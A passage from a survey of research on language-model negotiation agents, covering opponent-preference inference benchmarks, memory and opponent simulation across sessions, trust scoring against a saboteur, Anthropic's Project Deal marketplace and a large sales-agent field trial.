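*TERMS-Bench*, also from May 2026, more cleanly separates inferring an opponent's preferences from using them, though only for price. Each agent faces the same simulated opponent under three conditions: it infers the opponent's type itself, receives the exact Bayesian probability of each type, or is told the true type. If an agent earns 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 in these conditions, and the best possible policy earns 0.80, then poor inference accounts for 0.05 of the 0.30 shortfall, the remaining uncertainty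 for another 0.05, and poor use of correct information for 0.20. The strongest of the 13 agents tested nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the surplus they captured and how accurate their beliefs were.

Training may help with both problems. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (August 2026), GPT-5.2 wrote demonstrations that included guesses about the opponent's preferences and next move. A small model with 4 billion parameters negotiated better after training on them.

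### Memory of earlier sessions

A language model can be given transcripts of past sessions in its prompt, but this may not be enough to improve its results. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (February 2026), two Gemini-2.5-Flash models bargained over the same item 20 times, with access to every earlier session. In most cases, the average reward was about the same in the last five sessions as in the first five.

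The agents did better when they used the record to simulate the opponent. Before each move, the agent drafted five different strategies, each with a move, and played each one out to the end of the session against a model that imitated the opponent. It then made the move with the best simulated result. This raised the average reward for Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in both games tested and in every role. The simulated opponent became more accurate as the record grew.

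In one test with Gemini-2.5-Flash, the method still worked well when the seller's production cost changed at random before every session. The agent must therefore have been learning how the seller behaved, as agents had to in the 2022 competition league.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues gave agents a much smaller memory in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (October 2026). Five agents negotiated 20 times, with new issues and new preferences each time. One agent's secret goal was for the talks to fail, but the other four could reach a deal without that agent. After each negotiation, every agent scored how much it trusted each of the others, and only these scores carried over to the next.

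The agents ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash or Grok-4.1-Fast. They usually identified the saboteur within five negotiations, but the scores alone did not significantly increase agreement. The table shows how often Grok-4.1-Fast agents reached a deal in the setting with one hard bargainer. The ranges cover three ways of calculating trust.

| What the agents had | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
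| Scores only | 35.5–45.0% |
| Scores and instructions for using them | 58.0–68.5% |
| The scores from the second row, with instructions added | 61.5–66.0% |

The last row shows that the instructions worked mainly by changing how the agents used their scores, since the scores did not change. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose scores were the most accurate, the instructions made no significant difference.

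Like Cosentino and colleagues, Sarker and colleagues found that models did not fully use what they knew, but instructions closed part of this gap for one model. Sarker and colleagues' task may have been easier to explain in instructions. An agent that distrusts a party can discount that party's objections one vote at a time, whereas a good trade over ten terms depends on what both sides do over many turns.

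Little research tests whether a language model can learn one opponent's preferences over several sessions. The simulation study measured how well agents predicted behaviour, and Sarker and colleagues carried over trust but changed the preferences each time. *MERIT* (November 2026) notes that most research on persuasive dialogue covers single sessions, and that well-known negotiation datasets such as DealOrNoDeal and CaSiNo contain no long histories of dealings with the same person. A direct test would keep the opponent's preference weights fixed, as the 2017 competition did, and compare the model's estimate with the true weights after each session.

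### Bargaining for real people

In December 2025, Claude models spent a week buying and selling belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees could not step in once trading had begun, so each agent had to infer its user's preferences from an interview of less than ten minutes. One agent bought its user a snowboard that suited his taste but that he did not need, because he already owned an identical one.

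The agents also revealed information that a careful negotiator would withhold. One agent looking for a bicycle advertised that it had up to $100 to spend, which comes close to telling sellers its reservation price.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at random. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People did not notice the difference, and rated the fairness of their deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

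The experiment does not show whether Opus understood the other side better or just bargained better. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. This fits Cosentino and colleagues' finding that the first price matters a great deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining with private information, also concludes that a more capable model captures more of the available value.

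People have bargained both through such programs and against them. In ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* league, agents exchange offers and free text with a human opponent. The first full edition ended in August 2026, with separate winners for the agents' own results and for people's ratings of them.

*SPAR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest field trial with memory across sessions, which tested a GPT-4o sales agent with over 200,000 merchants on Alibaba's wholesale platform 1688. After each conversation, the agent writes notes on what the merchant objected to and what to try next time. These notes serve as an opponent model. The agent also keeps a playbook of sales strategies that it uses with all merchants, which serves as a domain model.

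The agent updates its confidence in a strategy only from outcomes that it attributes to the strategy and not to outside events:

confidence = (1 + successes) / (2 + attributed outcomes)

A new strategy starts at 0.5, and three successes in four attempts raise it to 0.67. The next table shows the improvement over a GPT-4o agent without notes or a playbook. Each merchant that completes the target transaction within seven days of the last conversation counts as one sale.

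| Version | Rise in sales rate | Rise in merchants reaching the first milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and playbook | 15.8% | 35.8% |
| Playbook only | 10.1% | 34.5% |
| Notes only | 12.6% | 22.3% |

Notes on the individual merchant added little at the first milestone, where the shared playbook accounted for most of the improvement, but they mattered more for completing the sale. This is consistent with general knowledge helping most with a stranger and specific knowledge becoming more useful later. The increases are relative, so a sales rate of 2 percent would rise to about 2.3 percent. The trial shows that remembering a customer can increase sales, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the notes accurately described what each merchant wanted, so it is not evidence that the agent had learned the customer's preferences.
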